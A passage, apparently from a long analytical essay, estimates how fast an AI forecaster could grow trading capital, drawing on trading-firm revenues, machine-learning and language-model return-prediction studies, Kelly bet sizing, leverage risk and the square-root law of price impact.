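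This year has been bigger still. Hedgeweek's *Hudson River Trading racks up record $11.4bn revenue amid market volatility* reports that Hudson River's second-quarter revenue nearly matched its total for 2025. Hedgeweek also reported that Jane Street's revenue for the year had passed $40 billion by mid-August, even after the firm lost about $15 billion in July.

Trading firms' owners keep only part of the revenue. Citadel Securities earned about $6.5 billion before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation on its $12.2 billion of revenue, according to Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities Nets Record $12 Billion Trading Haul* (2026). Hudson River kept $7.4 billion of its $11.4 billion as net profit. *Virtu Revenue Hits $1.19 Billion, but Q2 Profit Slips* (Chmiel, 2026) reports that Virtu, a smaller competitor, made $285 million on second-quarter revenue of $1.19 billion.

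Some of the revenue also comes from investments rather than market making. Rising valuations of stakes in private companies lifted Jane Street's profits in 2025. Fortune (2026) attributes part of the firm's July loss to an investment in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund focused on AI, and to wrong bets on Asian shares. The gains from such investments in good months are partly a risk premium. Hedge fund and market-maker totals also overlap, because a gain at Situational Awareness can appear in both.

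One part of high-frequency trading, in which computers trade within tiny fractions of a second, is easier to isolate. When a price changes on one exchange, quotes on others are briefly out of date, and the fastest firm can trade against them. This is called latency arbitrage. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured it using nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange in 2015. The messages included failed attempts to trade, so the researchers could see who lost each race as well as who won.

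The average race was worth only about £2, but the winnings came to about $42 for every $1 million of shares traded. Applying that rate to the world's share trading gives $4.8 billion for 2018, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion under different definitions of a race, and $6.5 billion for 2020, an unusually busy year. These estimates extrapolate from one exchange. They leave out currencies, bonds and most derivatives, so the total across all markets is probably higher.

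These figures contradict a claim from online debates about AI that a system controlling all high-frequency trading would earn only a billion or two a year. Hudson River alone made several times that in three months, and even the lowest estimate for latency arbitrage, counting only shares, is above $2 billion. A single owner might also earn more than today's firms combined, since it could charge customers more without losing them to a competitor. The people making the claim also called the sum small compared with the world economy, which is more defensible.

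### The size of the pool

The table compares the main totals with world output, taken as roughly $120 trillion a year, and with the value of all listed shares, taken as roughly $150 trillion.

| Total | Amount | Share of world output | Share of listed shares' value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge fund gains after fees, 2025 | $543 billion | 0.45% | 0.36% |
| Hedge fund alpha before fees, generous average for 2024 and 2025 | $200 billion | 0.17% | 0.13% |
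| Revenue of three market makers, 2025 | $64 billion | 0.05% | 0.04% |
| Latency arbitrage in shares, 2018 | $4.8 billion | 0.004% | 0.003% |

The second and third rows total about $264 billion. Including banks' trading desks and smaller firms would raise this figure, while removing risk premiums from the market makers' revenue would lower it. Roughly $300 billion a year seems a reasonable estimate of what traders now earn from forecasting and market making together, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

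The $10 million account that grows by 2% a day would be earning as much as all successful traders combined after about 21 months, when it held $60 billion. To keep growing at 2% a day, it would need to earn more than three times as much by the end of the second year. An AI that took over the business of every successful trader would therefore become extremely rich, but it would not sustain growth of 2% a day for even two years.

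A much better forecaster could increase total trading profits, because today's traders profit only from the mispricings they can find. It could also win money from investors who now trade at slightly wrong prices without anyone noticing. To earn $1 trillion a year from shares, it would have to take about 0.67% of their total value from other investors every year. By French's estimate, American investors gave up the same fraction each year for a quarter of a century and kept trading, but they paid it to thousands of firms rather than losing it to a single opponent.

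## How well machine learning forecasts returns

Machine learning provides the most direct evidence on whether a better forecaster could find mispricings that today's traders miss. In machine learning, a computer fits its own forecasting rule to past data. Researchers have simulated decades of trading with such models, and a few funds now base their trades on them.

### Scoring a forecast

A flexible model can fit any past record perfectly and still forecast badly. Researchers therefore rely on out-of-sample tests, which use data that played no part in building the model. The usual score is the out-of-sample R-squared:

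R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared returns)

A perfect forecaster has an R² of 100%, someone who always forecasts zero scores 0%, and anyone who does worse than that scores below 0%. Suppose a share returns 10%, −8% and 6% over three months, and the forecasts were 1%, −1% and 1%. The squared errors add up to 155 and the squared returns to 200, so R² is 1 − 155/200, or 22.5%. Good models of monthly share returns score below 1%.

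Such a score can still be worth a great deal. If forecasts are well calibrated, R² is roughly the square of the correlation between forecast and outcome, so an R² of 0.4% means a correlation of about 0.063. If returns are also normally distributed, a forecaster with that correlation would get the direction right about 52% of the time. On a share with a monthly volatility of 10%, the typical edge would be about half a percentage point a month.

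One bet like that is hardly worth making, but a thousand of them are. Richard Grinold's "fundamental law of active management" (1989) gives the approximate benefit of repetition:

information ratio ≈ correlation × √(number of independent bets a year)

The information ratio is yearly alpha divided by the volatility of that alpha, so it works like a Sharpe ratio for the part of the return that comes from skill.

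| Independent bets a year | Information ratio if R² is 0.4% | Information ratio if R² is 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| 120 | 0.69 | 2.2 |
| 1,200 | 2.2 | 6.9 |

The American share market had a Sharpe ratio of about 0.5 in Fama and French's data. A forecaster who made 100 independent bets a month, using forecasts with an R² of 0.4%, would have a Sharpe ratio about four times as high. If the bets had a combined volatility of 10%, the alpha would be 22% a year before costs.

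Shares in the same industry, or with the same recent history, tend to move together, so there are fewer independent bets than there seem to be, as with the published anomalies. The table also shows that a tenfold rise in R² only triples the information ratio.

### Neural networks and small companies

Shihao Gu, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu set the standard for this research in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (2020). They used monthly returns on nearly 30,000 American stocks from 1957 to 2016 and tested their forecasts on the last 30 years of that period. Their models had more than 900 predictors, built from 94 company characteristics, each company's industry and the state of the economy.

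An ordinary regression on all the predictors had an R² of −3.46%, because it fitted noise. The R² was 0.16% for a regression on only three characteristics (size, value and momentum) and 0.40% for the best neural network. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple calculations, so it can learn that one predictor matters more when another is high. An ordinary regression misses this unless somebody specifies it.

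Gu, Kelly and Xiu then simulated buying the tenth of shares with the best forecasts and selling short the tenth with the worst. The neural network's Sharpe ratio before trading costs was 1.35 when shares were weighted by market value, more than double that of the simple regression. It rose to about 2.4 when shares were weighted equally.

Equal weighting helps because much of the predictability is in the returns of very small companies. Avramov, Cheng and Metzker (2023), in *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions*, found that profits from such signals shrank considerably when they left out the smallest companies, companies in financial distress or periods of high market volatility. Trading costs reduced the profits further. finews.asia reports that, without the smallest companies, the strategy still returned an average of 3.56% a month during crises that included the 1987 crash.

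The forecasts may partly measure how hard a share is to trade. Quantpedia's *Decreasing Returns of Machine Learning Strategies* describes research in which monthly forecasts earned about twice the alpha of yearly ones. The monthly forecasts relied mostly on trading frictions, and the yearly ones on fundamentals such as valuations. A trader using the monthly forecasts would have to trade more often, and perhaps in shares that cost more to trade.

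### Can a model learn from 12 months of data?

*The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Malamud, Kelly and Zhou, 2024) argues that very large models can find patterns even in tiny samples, and that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are. It offers a mathematical proof and a test on the American share market.

The test forecasts the market's return one month ahead from 15 variables, such as the ratio of dividends to prices. The model computes a randomly weighted sum of the 15 variables and takes its sine and cosine. Repeating this 6,000 times with new random weights turns the 15 predictors into 12,000. The model then fits 12,000 coefficients to 12 months of returns. Infinitely many sets of coefficients fit those months perfectly, and the method picks the set whose coefficients are smallest overall. A strategy that used the forecasts to move in and out of the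 market performed well out of sample, although traditional statistical theory implies that such a model should forecast poorly.

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, worked out what the model was doing. With more predictors than months, its forecast is always a weighted average of the 12 past returns, and each month's weight depends on how closely its predictors resemble today's. For the model's 12,000 random predictors, this resemblance is approximately:

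similarity = exp(−2 × squared distance between the two months' original predictors)

Similarity falls from 0.82 at a squared distance of 0.1 to 0.14 at a squared distance of 1. Since most of the 15 variables change slowly, recent months resemble the current one most and get the largest weights, which results in a momentum strategy. When the variables become more volatile, the distances grow and the weights fall, so its bets also shrink.

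Nagel imitated the complex model with a much simpler rule. The rule gives the latest month a weight of 12/78, the month before 11/78, and so on down to 1/78, then divides the total by the recent variance of the predictors. It performed about as well as the complex model and accounted for most of that model's alpha.

To test whether the model had learned from the data that momentum pays, he also altered the historical returns so that gains tended to reverse. A model that learned from its data would have switched to trading on reversals, but this one kept following momentum and had a negative alpha. In another experiment, he scrambled the predictors to remove most of their information about returns while preserving how slowly and how erratically they moved. The model's alpha barely changed.

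Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, reply that the recent criticisms have little bearing on the theory or the original findings. According to *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026), they argue that rules based on the volatility of the predictors describe the model better than Nagel's momentum rule does. They may be right, but a better description of the rule would not show that the model learned it from 12 months of data, and Nagel's altered returns are strong evidence that it did not.

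Nagel's criticism applies less to Gu, Kelly and Xiu, who trained their models on decades of data from thousands of companies. But he warns that even several decades may be too short to learn a very complex pattern. More computing power would not help, because it cannot add months to the historical record.

### Language models and the news

A language model may need no price history to forecast returns, because it has knowledge from its general training. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 whether headlines were good or bad for the companies named in them. Their sample covered 4,123 American companies from October 2021 to May 2024.

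GPT-4 was very good at judging the market's initial reaction to news. A portfolio based on its reading of overnight headlines would have gained on 93% of days if it could have traded before the reaction, but nobody could have done that because prices moved as the news came out. A trader could have profited only over the next day or two, when prices tended to keep moving in the same direction. Buying on good news and selling short on bad news earned an average of 0.34% a day before costs.

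That is a sixth of the 2% a day in the $10 million example, which is remarkable for a model that nobody had trained to trade. But the strategy replaces all its holdings daily. For every $1 held on each side, it sells $1 of shares and buys $1 of others on both the long and short sides, which makes four trades. Costs of 0.085% a trade, or $8.50 on $10,000, would cancel the entire profit. Lopez-Lira and Tang conclude that only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could exploit the pattern.

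Larger models made better forecasts. A strategy based on GPT-4's forecasts had a Sharpe ratio of 2.97 before costs, against 1.66 for its predecessor GPT-3.5, while strategies based on most of the basic models lost money. GPT-4's forecasts gave little advantage after earnings reports and clinical trial results, to which prices adjusted quickly. They worked better after news that took more interpretation, such as share dealing by a company's executives.

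The profits also faded:

| Period | Sharpe ratio before costs |
|---|---|
| October to December 2021 | 6.54 |
| 2022 | 3.68 |
| 2023 | 2.33 |
| January to May 2024 | 1.22 |

Lopez-Lira and Tang think the spread of language models may explain the decline, though they call the evidence suggestive. The spread of these models cannot explain the whole decline, because much of it came before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Because of that release date, nobody could have used GPT-4 to earn the returns in the first two rows.

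### Look-ahead bias

Lopez-Lira and Tang began their sample in October 2021, after the model's training data ended in September, to avoid look-ahead bias. When a model trained on text up to 2024 judges a bank's headlines from early 2008, its forecast may draw on later reports of the financial crisis. The forecast will then look very accurate in a simulation, but that accuracy won't carry over to real trading.

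Many promising results come from testing language models on years that their training data already covered. *ChatGPT and DeepSeek* (2025) had GPT-3.5 classify front-page *Wall Street Journal* headlines from 1996 to 2022 as good or bad news, then used the share of each to predict the American market. The predictions were out of sample in the usual statistical sense, but GPT-3.5's training data probably covered most of those 27 years.

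One remedy for look-ahead bias is to hide company names, as the Tsinghua researchers did when they tested AI models on Chinese shares. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023) found that trading on headlines without the names beat trading on the originals, even in years covered by the model's training. General knowledge about a company apparently distracted the model from the news itself, and this hurt more than memory of later events helped. Hiding names may not disguise a famous event, though, and it also removes knowledge that a real trader would want to use.

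Researchers can also introduce hindsight through their choice of tools. Ed deHaan, Chanseok Lee, Miao Liu and Suzie Noh built an "AI analyst" to improve the portfolios of American mutual funds using only public information. According to CXO Advisory's *"Hire" an AI Analyst?* (2025), they retrained it every year on 170 variables, using only data available at the time. The model was a random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees.

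Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that the human managers produced an average alpha of $2.8 million a quarter from 1990 to 2020. The AI's changes added $17.1 million a quarter, and the AI beat 93% of managers over the lives of their funds, according to Fortune (2025). DeHaan said the team at first thought the numbers could not be real, but they spent a year checking and found no error.

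The dollar figures make the gain look larger than it is as a percentage. *The Shadow Price of "Public" Information*, a summary of the study, gives average fund fees of $3.6 million. If that is a quarterly figure and funds charged about 1% a year, the average fund held about $1.4 billion and the AI added nearly 5% a year, which would still be an excellent result. But Leo Breiman published the standard version of the random forest only in 2001, so no manager could have used this AI analyst in 1990. The study shows that public data contained unused information, but not that a trader of the time could have extracted it.

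### Trading in real time

Live tests avoid look-ahead bias because the outcomes have not happened yet. *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026) reports that AI agents' assessments of current conditions, or "nowcasts", predict share returns. Contests between language models have been less encouraging.

In the autumn of 2025, the company Nof1 ran a contest called Alpha Arena, in which six leading models each got $10,000 in real money to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for about 17 days. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and DeepSeek's model about 5%. The other four lost between 31% and 63%, with OpenAI's GPT-5 losing the most. Together the six accounts lost about 28% after trading fees.

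*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) had 21 language models trade in American shares and prediction markets with simulated money for 50 days. Models that people rated highly as chatbots did not trade better than the rest.

All these models are now out of date, and the contests were too short to tell skill from luck. Over 17 days, a trader would need an annualised Sharpe ratio above 9 for the average return to be two standard errors above zero. The large losses do show that some models took far too much risk, which is poor judgement even if their forecasts were sound.

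Bridgewater's AIA Labs fund, which bases its decisions mainly on machine learning, has raised more than $5 billion and returned 11% in 2025, Kumar reports. The firm's flagship fund, Pure Alpha II, did better that year, returning 34%, but one year is too short to judge either fund's skill.

AQR, an investment firm founded by former students of Fama, has a more impressive record. The journalist John Hyatt reports that its Equity Market Neutral fund, which holds about 2,000 long and short positions, returned 26.5% in 2025 and averaged 19.6% a year over five years. Most funds of its type averaged about 8%. AQR has increasingly used machine learning over this period, and Kelly, who defends the virtue of complexity, leads that work. One AQR executive described the technology as an evolution in the firm's methods. The firm still uses older signals such as value, so its returns do not show how much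 machine learning added.

### The gain over simpler methods

To measure that contribution, researchers have to compare simple and complex models on the same shares and deduct trading costs from the returns of both. Mikheil Esakia and Felix Goltz did this in a December 2025 study, which Swedroe (2026) summarises in *Machine Learning in Investing*. They used American shares from 1963 to 2021 and separately varied the number of predictors (six or 94) and whether the model could learn nonlinear relationships.

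In the usual academic set-up, each improvement added about 1% a month. Esakia and Goltz then left out the smallest companies and limited the models to predictors that investors knew at the time. The benefit of modelling complicated relationships fell to about 0.4% a month with 94 predictors, which was borderline statistically significant, and was not significant with six.

The benefit of more information lasted better, and was still about 0.7% a month, or a little over 8% a year, after trading costs. Costs reduced the overall return from 1.45% a month to about 0.79%. Even that return depended on including costs in the models' choice of trades, which cut trading costs by about two-thirds. The contribution of one popular signal, the tendency of last month's losers to rebound, fell from 0.41% a month to 0.03%.

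Much of the profit also depended on short sales. Without them, only the combination of 94 predictors and a complex model clearly beat the market, by 0.27% a month after costs, or about $320,000 a year on $10 million.

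## Sizing bets and the fastest rate of growth

A trader with a real edge can still go broke by staking too much on it. Bet sizing can matter even more than the forecast. In an experiment that showed players the next day's news before they traded, their results depended largely on how much they bet. The standard rule for sizing is the Kelly bet, which makes capital grow fastest in the long run. It comes from John Kelly, a Bell Labs researcher in the 1950s, not the Bryan Kelly of the machine-learning studies.

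### Deriving the Kelly bet

Suppose a bettor has probability p of winning b dollars for each dollar staked, and probability q = 1 − p of losing the stake. Staking everything gives the highest average wealth but is a poor way to get rich. On an even-money bet with a 55% chance of winning, people who staked everything 20 times in a row would finish with 6.7 times their starting capital on average. Only about one in 156,000 of them would win all 20 bets, and the rest would have nothing.

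A bettor who stakes a fixed fraction f of current capital multiplies it by 1 + bf after a win and by 1 − f after a loss. Logarithms turn this repeated multiplication into addition, so the long-run growth rate per bet is the expected logarithm of the multiplier:

g(f) = p ln(1 + bf) + q ln(1 − f)

Growth is fastest where a small change in f no longer affects it:

pb / (1 + bf) = q / (1 − f), which gives f = p − q/b

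For the 55% bet at even money, b is 1 and the Kelly bet is 0.55 − 0.45, or 10% of capital. The table shows what happens to $1,000 if exactly 550 of 1,000 bets win.

| Share of capital staked | Growth per bet | Final capital |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.38% | $42,600 |
| 10% | 0.50% | $149,700 |
| 20% | −0.01% | $870 |
| 30% | −1.6% | less than one cent |

The bettor in the third row has favourable odds and wins exactly as often as expected, but still loses money. Staking 20% of the bettor's money each time, one win and one loss turn $100 into $96, and the wins don't outnumber the losses by enough to make up for this.

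### Growth equals information

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, reached the rule through communication theory. He imagined a gambler with a private wire that reports baseball results while bookmakers are still taking bets at even money. If the wire is never wrong, the gambler stakes everything and doubles the money on each game. If it is right with probability p, the highest possible growth rate, counted in doublings per game, is:

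R = 1 + p log₂ p + q log₂ q

This is also the rate, in bits, at which the wire transmits information, as the mathematician Claude Shannon had defined it.

| How often the wire is right | Information per game | Growth per game |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.007 bits | 0.5% |
| 75% | 0.19 bits | 14% |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 44% |
| 100% | 1 bit | 100% |

Kelly suggested that the wire could stand for all the inside information available to an investor. On this reading, a forecaster's growth rate depends on how much it knows beyond what the price already reflects, and the maximum is very high. With a perfect wire, $10 million would grow to more than $32 trillion after 22 games, as long as someone kept matching the stakes.

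Leo Breiman proved in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961) that maximising expected log wealth, as the Kelly rule does, minimises the expected time to reach a very large target. He also proved that if a bettor's strategy remains substantially different, their wealth shrinks towards zero relative to the Kelly bettor's. Breiman assumed that the same game repeats. Paul Algoet and Thomas Cover removed that restriction in *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment* (1988), for an investor who uses all the information available at each stage.

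The advantage of Kelly betting can take a long time to show. The mathematician and investor Edward Thorp gives the example of a coin that wins 51% of the time, for which the Kelly bet is 2% of capital. After 10,000 tosses, a Kelly bettor has only about a 69% chance of being ahead of someone who stakes 1%, by the figures in Thorp (2006), *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*. The chance rises to 98% after 160,000 tosses, which would take a gambler years but an automated trading system perhaps a few weeks.

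The rule also assumes that winnings can go back into the next bet. Kelly described a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week and reinvest nothing. He should put the dollar on the bet with the highest expected profit. Traders whose strategy has reached its capacity are in a similar position, and their capital no longer grows exponentially however well they size their bets.

### Leverage and the Sharpe ratio

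Shares do not simply win or lose, so Thorp derives a version for prices that move continuously. If a strategy has an average yearly return m and volatility s, the risk-free rate is r and the trader uses leverage f, capital grows at the rate:

g(f) = r + f(m − r) − f²s²/2

The last term is the cost of volatility. A 10% gain and a 10% loss together cost 1% of capital, while a 20% gain and a 20% loss cost 4%, so doubling the leverage quadruples this cost. Growth is fastest when leverage equals the average excess return divided by the variance:

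f* = (m − r) / s²

Putting f* back into the first formula gives the highest possible growth rate, where S is the Sharpe ratio:

g(f*) = r + S²/2

For the S&P 500, Thorp uses rough estimates of an 11% return, 15% volatility and a 6% risk-free rate. The best leverage is then about 2.2, which raises growth from 9.9% a year to 11.6%. If the investor has to borrow at 8%, the best leverage falls to 1.3 and growth to 10%.

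Because the Sharpe ratio is squared, better strategies can grow much faster. The next table excludes the risk-free rate and is based on a strategy with 10% volatility before leverage.

| Sharpe ratio | Growth rate (S²/2) | $10 million after a typical year | Leverage | Volatility of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | $11.3 million | 5 | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | $16.5 million | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 200% | $74 million | 20 | 200% |
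| 3.2 | 512% | $1.67 billion | 32 | 320% |

Earning 2% a day for 252 trading days requires a growth rate of 252 × ln 1.02, or 499%. With Kelly betting, that takes a Sharpe ratio of √(2 × 4.99), or about 3.2. The strategy that Lopez-Lira and Tang built on GPT-4's reading of headlines had a Sharpe ratio of 2.97 before costs. Kelly bets on that strategy would have earned about 1.8% a day if trading had been free and unlimited. The case against 2% a day therefore has to rest on trading costs, limits to size or the risks of so much leverage, and not just on doubt that anyone could forecast well enough.

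Those risks are extreme. At the Kelly bet, the volatility of wealth equals the Sharpe ratio, so an account with a ratio of 3.2 has a yearly volatility of 320%, or about 20% a day. It would lose more than 16% of its value on roughly one day in six.

With leverage of 32, the forecaster would hold $320 million of positions on its first $10 million, and about $47 billion of positions by the end of the year. A sudden 3.1% fall in their value would wipe out the account, and lenders would probably force the forecaster to sell before then. For a strategy with 10% volatility, a 3.1% fall is about five times a typical daily move. If returns followed a bell curve, a fall that large would almost never happen, but real prices jump more often than a bell curve implies.

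The formula also assumes that a trader can adjust the position continuously as prices move. Thorp's counterexample is the crash of October 1987, when the S&P 500 fell about 20.5% in one day. His estimates for Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, gave a best leverage of 6.2. At that leverage, a similar fall would cost the investor about 127% of their capital. Thorp advised against borrowing that much and used a leverage of 2 as the cautious choice.

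### The cost of betting too much

Even if prices never jumped, a trader would have good reason to stay below the Kelly bet. For someone who stakes c times the Kelly amount, the growth rate becomes:

g = r + S²(c − c²/2)

At c = 2, the bracket is zero and all growth above the risk-free rate disappears. Thorp also gives x^(2/c − 1) as the probability that capital ever falls to a fraction x of its starting value when the risk-free rate is zero.

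| Stake compared with the Kelly bet | Share of maximum growth | Chance of ever losing half the starting capital | Chance of doubling before halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 44% | 0.8% | 99% |
| Half | 75% | 12.5% | 89% |
| Full | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| One and a half times | 75% | 79% | 56% |
| Double | 0% | 100% | 50% |

The formula for the chance of losing half does not include the Sharpe ratio. Brilliant and mediocre forecasters who make full Kelly bets therefore have the same 50% chance of losing half, because those with a larger edge also bet more.

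Betting half-Kelly reduces growth by a quarter and cuts the chance of ever losing half from 50% to 12.5%. The forecaster whose money could grow at 2% a day would instead earn about 1.5% a day, and have about $420 million after a year rather than $1.47 billion. Thorp says most of the gamblers and investors he knows of strongly prefer something close to half-Kelly.

In practice nobody knows the true edge, and overestimating it leads to overbetting. If the real edge is half the estimate, a trader who tries to bet full Kelly will bet twice the correct amount. Thorp expects such errors to be common in markets because some apparent patterns come from searching too hard through past data, conditions change, and successful methods attract money that reduces their returns.

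The GPT-4 strategy's Sharpe ratio before costs fell from 3.68 in 2022 to 1.22 in early 2024. If its volatility stayed the same, a trader who sized bets in early 2024 by the 2022 ratio would have staked three times the Kelly amount. The account would have shrunk at a rate of about 90% a year, even though the forecasts were still profitable on average.

Accurate estimates do not prevent very bad luck either. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) describes a simulation of 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14% of the stake. Ziemba and a colleague ran it 1,000 times, starting with $1,000 each time.

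| | Full Kelly | Half-Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest final wealth | $18 | $145 |
| Median | $17,269 | $8,043 |
| Highest | $483,883 | $111,770 |
| Runs that finished ahead | 870 | 954 |
| Runs that passed $100,000 | 166 | 1 |

Much better forecasts could reduce a trader's risk as well as speed up growth, if the trader is willing to bet less than the full Kelly amount. In the earlier table on repeated bets, forecasts with an R² of 4%, applied to 1,200 independent bets a year, gave an information ratio of 6.9. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio that high could grow 2% a day with a ninth of the Kelly bet. Its leverage would be about 8 instead of 32, and the chance of ever losing half the starting capital would be less than one in 100,000. These odds also depend on a correct estimate of the edge and on prices that do not jump.

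### Samuelson's objection

Paul Samuelson, whose proof explained why well-anticipated prices move unpredictably, argued against the Kelly rule for decades, though he accepted its mathematics. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979, reprinted 2011), he granted that someone who maximises expected log wealth will almost certainly end up richer than he would. But he was acting on his "own tastes for risk", and he argued that a high probability of finishing ahead did not oblige him to change them.

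Economists describe such tastes with a utility function, which measures how much a person values each level of wealth W. The Kelly bettor acts as if utility were ln W. For a more cautious person whose utility is −1/W, the best stake on the 55% bet is 5%, about half the Kelly bet. The stake stays at 5% whether ten bets remain or ten million, because the rare sequences that end in heavy losses matter too much to this person for a longer horizon to justify betting more.

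Kelly had already written that his reason for using logarithms had "nothing to do with" how the gambler values money. He used them because they add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them. Thorp (1975), in *Portfolio Choice and the Kelly Criterion*, likewise argues that these proven long-run properties distinguish log utility from the alternatives. Ziemba accepts that Samuelson's points are correct in theory, but replies that supporters of the rule never claimed it suited every preference.

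*The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner, 2025) clarifies what the two sides disagree about. It finds that, over very long periods, investors with a standard family of utility functions choose a Kelly portfolio designed for odds that differ from the true ones. Cautious investors act as if bad years will be more common than they almost certainly will be, and bold investors do the same with good years. Their choices depend on events whose probability shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows. Eden and her co-authors do not say whether these choices are a mistake.

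Samuelson was right that mathematics cannot determine what people should want. His objection has little effect on the highest growth rate, because it concerns whether to pursue growth at all. It matters more for predicting what a particular trader would do. A trader, human or AI, that valued every extra dollar equally would keep staking everything and almost certainly go broke. A deadline can also justify overbetting. In one of Thorp's examples, a gambler must turn $1 into $1,024 in ten even-money bets, which requires staking everything each time. With a 55% chance of winning each bet, this would work about once in 400 attempts.

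### Edward Thorp's record

Thorp has applied the rule to real money for longer than almost anyone. Shannon showed him Kelly's paper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1960, soon after Thorp had worked out how to get an edge at blackjack by tracking the cards already played. For a simple even-money bet, the Kelly stake equals the edge, so a bettor with a 1% advantage stakes 1% of capital. Thorp usually staked a little less, partly because players have to make small bets at a disadvantage while they wait for favourable cards.

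In 1994 Thorp tested a computer scientist's sports betting system with a $50,000 bankroll. It made a profit of $123,000 in 101 days, a compound growth rate of about 1.2% a day. Thorp had used low estimates of the edge because overbetting does more harm than underbetting. He attributes part of the profit to luck, but the bankroll did grow at more than half the rate in the $10 million example. He stopped because the system needed someone in Nevada to carry large amounts of cash between casinos, and because his other businesses paid better.

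Thorp's investment partnership began using the Kelly rule in 1969 to trade convertible securities, such as bonds that holders can exchange for shares. Over 28 and a half years, the partnership and its successors returned about 20% a year, with a volatility of about 6% and almost no correlation with the share market. Thorp estimates that they made about 1.25 million bets averaging $65,000 each, which makes luck an unlikely explanation. At 20% a year, their capital would have grown about 180-fold over the whole period. A return of 2% a day would produce the same growth in just over a year of trading.

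If safe bills paid an average of about 7% over those years, the partnership's Sharpe ratio was a little above 2. With free and unlimited trading, the partnership would have used about 36 times as much leverage under the Kelly formula as it actually did, and its capital would have grown more than tenfold every year. In a similar calculation for a company's portfolio, Thorp calls the fully leveraged version foolish, because prices jump, trading and borrowing cost money, and nobody knows the true average returns.

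## The price impact of large trades

A large buyer pushes the price up and a large seller pushes it down, an effect traders call price impact. It limits how much money a trader can make from a correct forecast, however much capital the trader has. Thorp's growth formulas leave out this effect because they assume that a trader can buy any amount at the current price.

### Splitting a large order

Suppose investors trade about $1 billion of a company's shares each day, and a forecaster wants to buy $10 million. Sellers post offers on the exchange, each to sell a set number of shares at a set price. Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025) report in *The "double" square-root law* that the offers at the best price for Tokyo's most heavily traded shares typically total 0.01% of a day's volume. For this company, that would be $100,000. A single $10 million order would use up those offers at once,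 and the forecaster would have to buy the rest at higher prices.

Traders therefore split the purchase, known as a metaorder, into many small "child orders" and wait for new offers to appear between them. In the Tokyo data, metaorders were typically 0.1% to 1% of a day's volume. Those as large as 10% were rare and took about 90 minutes on average.

A forecaster's large purchase raises the price even if no one knows why the forecaster is buying. The market makers who sold the shares raise their next offers in case the forecaster comes back for more, and they also want to replace the shares they sold. Those shares eventually have to come from investors who are willing to own fewer of them, and it takes a higher price to get enough of these investors to sell.

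### The square-root law

Researchers have found that the average impact of a metaorder follows a simple formula:

impact = Y × s × √(Q/V)

Q is the size of the order, V the daily volume, s the daily volatility and Y a constant near 1. The $10 million order is 1% of daily volume, so with a volatility of 2% and Y taken as 1, it raises the price by 2% × √0.01, or 0.2%. A $40 million order raises it by 0.4%, so buying four times as much only doubles the impact.

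The formula leaves out how long the order takes. A trader who buys slowly enough to make up only 0.1% of the market's trading has about the same impact as one who buys the same amount ten times faster.

Robert Almgren and colleagues published one of the classic measurements in 2005, using orders from Citigroup. In their data, impact grew with order size raised to the power of 0.6, where an exact square root would give 0.5. The table shows their result with some later ones, from a list compiled by Sato and Kanazawa (2024) in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*

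| Market | Period | Metaorders | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| American shares (Almgren) | 2001–2003 | 29,509 | 0.6 |
| London shares | 2002–2004 | 90,393 | 0.5 |
| American shares | 2007–2009 | 6.9 million | 0.47 |
| Bitcoin | 2011–2013 | 1 million | 0.5 |
| Options | 2013–2016 | 450,000 | 0.4–0.43 |

Many of the earlier studies relied on the records of one bank or fund, whose habits could have skewed the results. Sato and Kanazawa avoided this by using every order on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over eight years, along with codes that let them follow each trading account. They measured the exponent 2,299 times, counting a stock twice if it traded both before and after the exchange changed its system in 2015. Each measurement used more than 100,000 metaorders. The average exponent was 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071.

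When they simulated a market with an exponent of exactly 0.5, their method again returned 0.489, with nearly as much scatter as among the real shares. Most of the variation between shares could therefore be sampling noise. The exponent also averaged 0.493 across 1,293 individual traders, so the law does not seem to depend much on who is trading.

Their average for Y was 0.84, but they measured volatility by the gap between the day's highest and lowest prices. For a random walk, that gap is about 1.6 times the standard deviation, so a Y of 1 or slightly more is reasonable when volatility is measured by the standard deviation.

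The law also appears in data without account codes. In *Generating realistic metaorders from public data*, Maitrier, Loeper and Bouchaud (2025) assigned anonymous trades to imaginary traders at random and recovered the square-root law for European share futures and seven Paris shares, although they had to tune the number of traders to get a realistic Y for the futures. In *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, Vasaikar (2026) reconstructed 1,012 metaorders in Apple shares and estimated an exponent of 0.50, but with so few orders, the data are consistent with any exponent from 0.32 to 0.66.

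### Why a square root?

Researchers still disagree about the cause. Kyle's model, in which market makers try to infer what informed traders know, predicts that impact rises in proportion to order size. Two later models tie the exponent to the distribution of order sizes in each stock, but Sato and Kanazawa found no correlation between the exponent and that distribution.

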